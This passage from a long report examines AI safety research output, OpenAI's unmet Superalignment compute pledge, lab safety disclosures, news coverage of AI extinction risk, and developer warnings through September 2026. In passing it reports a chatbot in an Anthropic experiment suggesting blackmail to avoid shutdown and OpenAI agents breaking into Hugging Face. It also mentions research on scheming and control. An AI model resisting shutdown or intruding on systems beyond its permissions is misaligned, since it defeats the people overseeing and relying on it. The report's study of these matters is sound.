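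Most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. A second search checked the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety groups, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked the matches. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a connection, compared with only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available. The search will have missed some connections, because the list was incomplete and some authors thank their mentors in an appendix. But even if the true number for 2026 were twice as high, more than two-thirds of the papers would have no such connection. This probably explains much of the conflict with the headcounts, which cover only people at known safety organisations.

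Some of the increase may be relabelling. A researcher who tricked image classifiers in 2019 might be tricking chatbots in 2025 and calling it safety. A classifier given only titles and abstracts could not easily measure how much the work had changed. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 are about interpretability and 457 about training models to behave as intended. Only 34 are about AI systems that scheme or deceive, and nine are about control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do. Counting conference papers somewhat understates the work on these newer subjects, because much safety work appears only in reports and blog posts.

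Companies' own publications are a weaker guide to their effort on safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify research published by AI companies as safety or non-safety, based on the titles. The study warns against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because a paper in an index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page. A company that publishes its safety research but keeps its best training methods secret will also appear to devote a larger share of its work to safety than it does.

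### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute means computing power) in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

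The phrase "secured to date" limited the pledge to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later purchases of chips would not increase it. The announcement dedicated this computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligent systems, although later accounts usually describe it as the new team's own budget. The team was OpenAI's main bet for solving that problem, but the company expected many other teams to contribute.

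*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team received far less than 20%. OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between those reviews, but managers routinely turned the team down. One source said nobody had ever settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the computing power arriving in the final year.

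Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned its members.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of them feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five said the team's shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever joined a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, but another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. Leike supported the main point under his own name, though, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Other teams may have used some of the promised computing power for alignment, or OpenAI may have meant to provide most of it later, although disbanding the team makes the second explanation harder to believe.

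OpenAI said that it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, but saw a possible case for the change, since safety researchers who work beside the people building the models may have more influence on them. The change makes the pledge almost impossible to check, because the safety researchers no longer have a separate allocation.

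Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the promised chips would soon have been a small part of its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, chips that made up 20% of the total in mid-2023 would make up about 2% two years later. If capacity then grew 2.5 times a year, as OpenAI's internal forecasts roughly imply, the share would be below 0.4% when the four years ended in 2027. These figures use the generous reading of the promise, in which the whole 20% is available throughout. If the promise meant 5% a year, the shares would be a quarter as large.

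Companies still disclose little about how they divide their computing power. Anthropic's filing for its share sale, quoted in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), describes "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development, customers and internal use. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025, and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers. The estimate does not separate out how much of the $4.1 billion went to safety. Gan, an economist modelling how a company should divide its chips, had to assume that safety receives 5% of all computing power.

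Inspectors would struggle to fill this gap. Gan notes that large quantities of chips are easy to detect and that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is much harder to tell a safety experiment from a capabilities experiment.

### Which test results companies publish

Developers publish the results of capability tests far more consistently than those of safety tests. Stanford HAI compared what companies had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers gave scores on standard capability tests in subjects such as advanced science, competition mathematics and programming. Stanford HAI also looked for results on nine tests of safety and responsible AI, including tests of bias, factual accuracy and resistance to harmful requests. It found none for most combinations of model and test, and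 Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of the nine.

A company with a blank may still have done the work. Stanford HAI points out that developers test their models internally and pay people to attack them to find weaknesses, but rarely report the results on a common set of tests. They may have replaced a public test with a harder one of their own. Some qualities are also difficult to score with a single measure. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool, for example, may make no sense for medical diagnosis.

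That excuse is weaker for tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests or resists attempts to trick it, because those tests apply to almost any chatbot. Companies also have a commercial reason to publish good scores in mathematics and programming. Without common safety tests, customers and regulators cannot compare the safety of two models or check a company's claim that its models have become safer.

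The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies reveal about their models, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI lists computing resources among the major remaining gaps in disclosure.

### Should a third of research budgets go to safety?

In a May 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio and 24 colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to funding for capabilities, although a company that spent a third on safety could still spend twice as much on capabilities.

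The proposed third applies to research and development budgets, not to the hundreds of billions that companies are spending on data centres. For Anthropic, at its 2026 rate of about $19.5 billion a year, a third would be $6.5 billion. The total also depends on accounting, because a company that rents chips may record them as research costs, while one that owns them may record them as capital spending.

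What counts towards the third is just as uncertain. The proposal includes work on bias, reliability in unfamiliar situations and better methods for supervising models. This list is so broad that a company that also counted its training on human feedback might come close to a third without changing anything. The rule would need an agreed definition and an outside auditor to have much effect.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a larger share for safety would slow capabilities research. It starts with a company that puts 50% of its computing power into capabilities research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Raising safety to a third of all research computing power would take it from 5% to about 18% of the company's total. If the difference came entirely from capabilities research, that research would lose 27% of its computing power. Progress at any given level of capability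 would slow by only about 14%, because research speed in the model's baseline rises with the square root of computing power. The starting shares and the square root are assumptions, so the 14% is an illustration. It suggests that giving safety a third would slow capabilities research noticeably but come nowhere near stopping it.

A more serious problem is that the field may not be able to use so much money. The $6.5 billion from Anthropic alone would come to almost $11 million a year for each of the 600 technical safety staff counted in 2025. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that a shortage of senior researchers was holding organisations back. Newcomers are easier to find, as research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the entire field a year earlier. But many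 of them will need supervision from senior researchers.

Companies can get around the shortage by spending much of the money on computing power, which Leike's team lacked, and by transferring experienced staff from capabilities research. OpenAI argued in 2023 that aligning superintelligence was fundamentally a machine-learning problem, and that experts who had never worked on alignment would be critical to solving it. Moving to a third within a year would probably encourage companies to relabel existing work, but a gradual increase over several years looks feasible.

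Other hazardous industries offer little support for the specific figure. Bengio and colleagues cite medicines, nuclear energy and aviation as examples of effective oversight, but they do not say what share of research spending in those industries goes to safety. That share would be hard to calculate, because a clinical trial tests both whether a drug is safe and whether it works, and an aircraft engineer who prevents an engine failure is also making a product that airlines will buy. AI developers also know much less about how their products fail than those industries do, which could justify a larger share for safety research in AI.

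People sometimes compare AI safety with large scientific projects. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, its author cited about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and concluded that a few thousand focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. These figures are approximate because they came from a chatbot with web search. A bigger problem with the comparison is that AI safety researchers do not agree on what would count as success, whereas everyone knew what a finished genome would look like.

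Aviation and medical device companies make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a product's risks are acceptable. Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. The amount a developer had to spend would then depend on the system. It might need very little to show that a weak model is safe, but far more than a third of its research budget to show the same for a model that could escape human control.

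## How the news media divide their coverage

News coverage is easier to study than a company's research budget, because anyone can read the articles. But the results depend heavily on how researchers decide what each article is about. The available studies suggest that extinction took up a small part of AI news up to late 2024, but their findings conflict on whether the coverage as a whole favoured the industry. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of articles or web searches for September 2026, when warnings about extinction led television news in the United States.

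### How a content analysis works

In a content analysis, researchers collect a sample of articles, define categories, and have people or a language model assign each article to one or more of them. In a large example, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos started with 1.2 million links to English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that used any of 41 terms connected with AI. They kept only links to national news outlets that an independent website had rated for political leaning. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the remaining articles, which left 42,853. The researchers then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find harms from AI in these articles and summarise each harm in a short statement. It found harms in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

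Two of the researchers separately sorted 1,060 of the statements into categories. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Their score of 0.97 is extremely high, but they had developed many of the definitions themselves while coding, so outsiders might have agreed less often.

GPT-4o sorted the same statements so that the researchers could check its accuracy before using it on the rest. Recall is the share of a category's true cases that a model finds, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that belong in the category. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the two and is 1 for a perfect classifier, averaged only 0.60 across all the categories. The researchers therefore reported results for only the six of their 12 broad categories in which recall was at least 70%. Precision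 in some of these was still only in the low to mid 60s.

Errors of this kind partly cancel out in a total. If a model finds 70 of every 100 true cases, and 65% of the cases it flags are correct, it will flag about 108 cases for every 100 true ones. The total is nearly correct even though more than a third of the flagged cases are wrong.

The choice of denominator can affect these figures more than the choice of classifier. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the articles that reported a harm, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of the full sample of 42,853. The share of AI stories that mention any harm, 38% here, measures how often the coverage raises harms. The share of those stories that mention existential risk measures how much attention it gets relative to other harms. Both shares can fall while the number of stories about existential risk stays the same. A month of enthusiastic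 product reviews would lower the first, and a scandal over faked images would lower the second.

Both figures also treat a passing mention in the last paragraph like a front-page investigation, so they are poor measures of prominence.

### Extinction and other risks from 2022 to 2024

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* reported the share of articles that mentioned each of six categories of harm, and existential risk ranked fifth. The shares add up to more than 100% because an article can mention several harms.

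| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The existential category includes loss of control and AI systems that act against human interests, so the share for extinction alone was probably lower. But the researchers put chatbots' instructions for building biological weapons under content safety, though some people would consider that an existential risk. The ranking also omits categories GPT-4o could not identify reliably, including risks to do with power. European and Middle Eastern outlets gave existential risk the most attention, at 9.0% of articles, and African outlets gave it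 the least.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same team, compared 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Its seven categories differ from the first study's and come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, reaching an F1 score of 0.90 on 300 statements that people had already sorted.

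In this study, 20.0% of American articles and 21.4% of Israeli ones fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". These shares are far higher than the 7.24% for AI safety in the larger study because the two studies coded articles differently. The category here includes extinction as well as problems such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. Neither study's totals can be used to confirm the other's, because both draw on the same database for the same months.

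Coverage of AI risk differs between countries, even among outlets that publish in English, so no single figure can describe how the media cover it. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of South African articles, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Malicious use, which includes disinformation and cyberattacks, ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia. Only privacy and security showed no statistically significant difference between countries.

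Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning. The table leaves out outlets near the centre.

| Type of risk | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning outlets did. Many of their examples concerned bias against conservatives, or Google's Gemini showing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about police who arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. An editor on either side could reasonably think that the other side's coverage ignored discrimination.

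Coverage of safety failures split in a similar way. Left-leaning outlets concentrated on what AI systems do badly, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on dangerous abilities, including the ability to wipe out humanity. This fits the 27-country study, in which existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Environmental risk appeared in 0.7% of right-leaning articles and 2.4% of left-leaning ones. The American comparison includes only about 460 right-leaning articles, so its results are tentative.

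### Industry as a source of news

Much of the evidence that companies lead the coverage predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Rasmus Nielsen, who directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, summarises it in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A 2018 study at the institute, led by J. Scott Brennen, found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. A Canadian team found that their country's established media treated AI more as business news than as science, and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies, most of which reported growing coverage with a largely positive and economic slant.

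The 60% figure shows that companies strongly influenced when AI became news and what the stories were about. Reporters did not necessarily believe what companies told them, since an article about a product launch can still be scathing.

Research on later coverage finds more caution. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. They found a recurring message that AI would inevitably change the world, but nobody could know how. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães thinks this still served the large technology companies, because readers who think a technology is inevitable have little reason to resist it. In his view, even a frightening article can help the industry,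 so counting positive and negative articles would not show whether coverage helps it.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading American dailies and also found a cautious tone, with more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This helps reconcile the newer findings with the older ones, since coverage should have been more positive in a period when reporters relied more on companies.

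Coverage also differs by region. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. Two language models stated the moral of each story, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it. For North American stories, the models' keywords leaned towards "risk", "greed" and "skepticism", among others, and away from "progress" and "cooperation". The two models often chose different keywords for the same story, although human judges found most of both models' choices at least moderately relevant.

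Piper and Pearman checked whether the caution had much to do with AI. They compared 8,924 articles mainly about AI with 4,000 that their search had found but that were mainly about something else. They estimated that a North American article had a 33.1% chance of being negative if it was about AI, and a 40.8% chance if it was not. In the other regions, the chance was below 15% for articles about AI. North American articles about AI were thus more likely to be negative than those from other regions, but less likely than North American articles about the other subjects in the sample.

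They also found that cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American AI coverage. The gap fell to 5.0 points once they adjusted for whether each article's tone was negative. That adjustment probably removes too much, because an article may be negative because its author is worried about AI. The comparison with articles on other subjects is better evidence that American caution about AI partly reflects the normal tone of American news.

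Positive coverage continued elsewhere. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of 498 hand-coded articles were positive and 32% were neutral. The sample covered AI in Danish companies, a subject that lends itself to stories about firms adopting useful tools. Coverage of AI in schools or elections might well have differed.

The studies conflict partly because they cover different periods and countries and use different methods. Coverage began with product announcements and became more critical as AI came into wider use. North American outlets are more negative than many others, and researchers who select business stories find more optimism. None of the studies follows the same newspapers with the same categories from 2018 to 2026, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributes.

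Industry sources are also not necessarily optimistic. A company researcher who predicts extinction counts as an industry source, as does a company executive who announces a new model. A newspaper could therefore rely heavily on industry sources even if it printed only warnings.

### Do frightening stories crowd out the rest?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes about what she calls the "AI panic", argues that some journalism prioritizes possible extinction and so diverts attention from discrimination, inequality and AI's use of energy and water. Nielsen accepts that such stories exist, but thinks research on the coverage as a whole points to a different problem: reporters too often take the industry's claims at face value.

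The figures for 2022 to 2024 mostly support him on the amount of coverage. Among articles reporting a harm in the 27-country study, 13.0% mentioned discrimination and bias and 13.6% mentioned privacy, each nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risk. Economic harm appeared in 25.3%. By October 2024, stories about extinction had done little, if anything, to crowd out these subjects.

Weiss-Blatt has a better case on the environment, since about four times as many articles mentioned existential risk as mentioned environmental harm. Still, editors might have neglected data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. To show that extinction stories crowded out environmental ones, a researcher would need to track coverage week by week and check whether environmental stories became fewer as extinction stories increased, after allowing for other events.

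The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 groups and finds that some groups' shares of the coverage have grown while others have declined. A falling share does not necessarily mean less coverage, because the shares must add up to 100%. If stories about cyberattacks triple and stories about privacy double, privacy's share can fall even though twice as many stories cover it. The data come from the OECD's monitor of incidents and hazards reported by news outlets, which are likely only a subset of all those that happen, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor is a better source on what AI systems have done than on how often the press repeats forecasts.

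### Coverage in 2025 and in September 2026

The available counts for 2025 show which companies and people got attention more clearly than which risks did. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), by the media-measurement firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles from 500 leading outlets in 37 markets. OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage, Elon Musk 27%, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia 13%, and Dario Amodei 4%. Amodei is one of the executives most associated with warnings about AI, so press attention that year did not go mainly to the people who gave them. Altman has also warned about AI, but he runs the company behind the best-known chatbot, so his share must include a great deal of ordinary business news.

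Carma's next analysis, *Perceptions of AI* (2026), covers 6,006 articles from January to June 2026. The two totals count the articles Carma analysed and may be a poor guide to how many the outlets published, so they don't show that coverage was flat.

A count from outside the news media suggests how quickly interest in AI had grown. Gizmodo (2025) reported an analysis of the most popular posts on Hacker News, a forum for people who work in technology. It found 39 posts about AI in the first quarter of 2019, 89 in the last quarter of 2022, and 174 in the first quarter of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. It found 337 in about the first half of the third quarter of 2025. Programmers are an unusual audience, though, and the count does not separate excitement from fear.

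The evidence for September 2026 consists mainly of social media figures and descriptions of individual broadcasts. Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. The post had over 110 million views the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini (2026). Wikipedia had an article about him within a day, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

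Earlier resignations had reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post got about 150 times as many views as Sharma's in roughly the same length of time. One person may account for several views, but the way X counts them is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

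Lichtenberg doubts that the argument was new, since more senior people had given similar warnings. He points instead to the support Coxon received from researchers still at Anthropic, and to an audience already angry about data centres. He also suggests an availability cascade, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described as a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. The trigger can be as trivial as which accounts happen to share a post first. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of the audience is no evidence about whether Coxon was right.

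Television followed about a week later. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026) complained that NBC's *Today* opened on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!" Bonilla's *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026) describes AI as the top story on all three networks' evening programmes and says CBS's treatment was more balanced. ABC led with the subject on 15 September too, after President Trump had dismissed the warnings as a "hoax". Fox News and Bonilla's outlet, the conservative watchdog NewsBusters, both disapproved of the coverage and had a motive to pick the most alarming moments. Their accounts show that the story led the news, but give little idea of how much of the month's AI coverage it filled.

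Other outlets took the opposite line. The newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), which is critical of the network, summarised 20 hours of Fox News from the week ending 20 September and concluded that it had defended the AI industry. From 2022 to 2024, by contrast, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones did. One week of one network's coverage does not establish a trend, and outlets can mention a risk without endorsing it. But the dispute between Trump and the AI developers may have changed which side's media take extinction seriously, and a new content analysis could test that.

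Media critics on the left and the right made similar complaints. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, wrote that the technology industry had persuaded the press to "hyperventilate" over doomsday talk. In France, Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, called the episode a media panic that delighted the industry. Bonilla suspected a press campaign to help AI companies capture their regulators. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026), a media columnist at *The Irish Times*, made the milder criticism that the coverage left readers short of answers. This criticism is about the quality of the coverage, so it could be fair however much space the subject deserved.

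### Who pays for attention

Companies can get into the news by releasing a product, but AI safety groups have had to find other ways to reach the public. For about a decade, wealthy AI safety donors mostly funded work aimed at elite institutions, spending hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks, research and training. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, describes a turn towards people who make videos for large audiences.

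ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make with it drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many. An episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The creators already had these audiences, so the figures show how many people a sponsor can reach, but not how many of them would have chosen a video about extinction.

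Other groups train or fund creators. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator and plans to spend $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Even if the whole movement spends 20 times that $1.2 million on creators, most of the money will still go to research and training.

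Sponsored creators do not always share their sponsors' views. Green said that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. On his own channel, he has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on how AI could destroy humanity. Many sponsored videos avoid the most extreme forecasts and explain topics such as how quickly AI systems are improving.

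Alarming videos still attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz says the video did badly at first but got 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The new title may not have caused the increase, since YouTube might have promoted the video later anyway. But the video does show that the AI safety movement, like the companies, uses industry research for publicity.

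Safety advocates disagree about whether to open with the risk of extinction. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, tells strangers that "we might all die" and finds that they want to hear more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warning of extinction may be a poor way to mobilise people, and reports little strong evidence that heavy coverage of prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI.

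The spending has also become a political issue. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. On his side of the debate, Meta, OpenAI and investors allied with Trump fund political groups that oppose restrictions on AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit for AI fairness and accountability, as saying that money for the two camps has polarised the field while civil rights need more attention. Her complaint is a version of the distraction hypothesis that blames the funders of both camps.

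News organisations also have ties to the industry. The same article discloses that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI. Neither a partnership like this nor a safety group's grant for a video proves that the work is biased or dishonest, but disclosure lets the audience judge for itself.

Paid promotion cannot explain much of the attention in September 2026. Sponsors had spent months paying to reach audiences of one or two million. Coxon's post on X, a researcher's resignation announcement, got more than 80 times as many views in two days as ControlAI's sponsored episode of *SciShow* had by April. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because watching a video takes more effort than scrolling past a post. The earlier videos may also have made some people more willing to listen.

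## What AI developers have warned of

By the fourth day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly backed slowing AI development. People in and around the industry had by then been issuing warnings for 12 years. Their claims and requests vary widely, and news reports often blur the differences.

### Warnings, forecasts, risk disclosures and requests for laws

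A warning tells people that something may do grave harm, so that they can act, while a forecast states how likely the harm is, ideally by a given date. In his reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger gave both, warning that AI could kill all humans and putting the chance above 10% within a decade. A warning that gives no number is almost impossible to prove wrong, because "could" is compatible with a chance of one in three or one in a million.

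Companies that sell shares to the public must also tell investors what might go wrong. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that for Anthropic and OpenAI these risks might include existential ones. Lawyers have good reason to list even remote dangers, because investors can sue over one that the company left out. A risk disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of what executives fear than an essay they chose to write.

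Executives can ask for a law without predicting a catastrophe. In June 2026 Amodei published an essay alongside an Anthropic proposal for a law on testing the most advanced models. A lawmaker could support such tests out of concern about cyberattacks while thinking talk of extinction is absurd. Coxon spoke of extinction, but he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions".

### Musk and Altman in 2014 and 2015

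The fear is much older than the AI companies. ABC News traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that machines would one day take over from people. Within ten years, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives.

Elon Musk brought the idea to a much larger audience. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "we are summoning the demon". He added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level.

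Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as *Experts are highly concerned* quotes him. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* later quoted the line without the opening "probably". Altman also wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology.

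Neither man was running an AI company when he gave these warnings. They helped found OpenAI in December 2015, ten months after Altman's first post.

### The pause letter, Hinton and the extinction statement of 2023

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the subject urgent for many more people. Early in 2023 Altman described the bad case for AI as "lights out for all of us". In an open letter in March, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, which listed dangers including propaganda, lost jobs and the loss of control of civilisation.

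Altman and Amodei did not sign. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to the timing, but it covers only technical research, and governments could have used six months to write rules.

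Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023. He told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly". He was concerned mainly about the technology and the competition to build it.

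On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it does with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about all three to sign. Someone could sign it while believing that extinction was unlikely, since people also prepare for unlikely pandemics.

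When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team that July, it wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". In an interview the same year, Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%.

### Employees, scientists and executives in 2024 and 2025

In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of them anonymously. They listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to human extinction. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Hinton and Bengio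 endorsed the letter.

The two scientists went much further in October 2025, when they signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported developing it and scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

Company leaders continued to warn about AI. In February 2025 Musk put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%, and in September Amodei said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The following month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in an essay that some fear of AI was appropriate. He wanted the public to press companies to disclose what they know. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic co-founder warns that you should be afraid of AI*, Clark wanted people anxious about jobs to "force us to share economic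 data", and people worried about children to demand monitoring.

### January to July 2026

At the start of 2026, Amodei published a long essay on the risks, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), in which he described humanity as entering a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage". He also criticised "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is certain and, more generally, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. In February, Mrinank Sharma gave a broader and vaguer warning on leaving Anthropic. Müller (2026) reported it in *The world is in peril*, a title taken from Sharma's own words.

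The tone of developers' warnings changed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Semafor reported that Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally" and said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved. OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition from AI workers to "pace the frontier". Semafor counted 1,224 signatures, and Nolan later put the number above 1,300. Amodei used the petition's phrase for the title of his September essay.

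The industry had no consensus. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions and said he was surprised by how much of the discussion was "filled with doom". Musk preferred that rival laboratories review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

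### September 2026: Pachocki and Coxon

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*, an essay the company published on 6 September 2026. He said he was concerned that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. He expected AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

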